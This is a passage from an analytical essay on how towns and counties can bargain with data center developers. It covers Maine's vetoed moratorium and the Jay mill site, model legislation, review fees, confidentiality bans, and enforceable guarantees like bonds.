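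That conflict decided the outcome in Maine. In April 2026 legislators passed a pause on data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay, and the legislature didn't override the veto. The mill had about 230 workers when it shut in 2023. The data center's backers promised about 100 permanent jobs, but nobody had a better offer for the site.

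Jay's history also bears on whether a small town can control a large company. About 1,200 workers struck at the mill in 1987, and its owner, International Paper, permanently replaced them. During the strike, residents approved an ordinance that let the town enforce pollution rules against the mill. Jay had about 5,000 people and the mill was its dominant employer, but the town had an organized union to push for the ordinance.

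### Who benefits from local control

In a Salon commentary, *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, Nicholas Liu (2026) argues that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. Thornock's preference for dealing with Natrona County fits that view. But West Virginia's 2025 law helped developers by taking power away from counties, and the 603 local restrictions Miklian counted show that small governments can resist. They seem better at refusing than at bargaining, since a good contract requires lawyers, engineers and months of negotiation, whereas they can pass a moratorium with one vote.

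Shared help could narrow that gap. *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, adapts an AI Now Institute toolkit and offers a help desk. It comes from Local Progress, a network that wants to stop or slow data centers. The Center for Water Policy's *AI-Data Centers* (2026) provides model legislation. Counties that would welcome a data center on good terms also need advice, and may prefer a source neutral about the industry.

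Developers could pay for a county to hire its own lawyer and engineer. Wyoming already charges applicants for the cost of reviewing their projects, but it limits the fee to $100,000, which is 0.01 percent of a $1 billion project. A fee of 0.1 percent would raise $1 million, enough to hire both.

Banning confidentiality agreements would let officials compare offers and ask other host towns how a company behaved. The ban should apply statewide, or developers will favor the counties that still sign them. It could still allow secrecy while the developer is buying land. Canada's payment law suggests another rule, publishing what each company pays and gives even if other terms stay private.

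### Form without enforcement

The older remedies worked best when someone other than the developer already had the means to enforce them. The minister could withhold the Ekati mine's permits, and a coal regulator holding a bond backed by a third party could collect even if the company went bankrupt. Cedar Rapids has similar leverage because it can stop a tax exemption. A county that holds a bank guarantee for clean-up does too.

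Most corporate pledges and gifts, and job estimates like Meta's in El Paso, copy the form of a benefit agreement without that leverage. A removal plan backed only by the developer repeats the mistake of self-bonding. Wyoming's siting law still includes a hearing, a forecast and an aid formula, but a data center in an industrial park can avoid all three. Lancaster falls in between, because the city can measure whether its limit is met but would have to be willing to go to court to enforce the contract.
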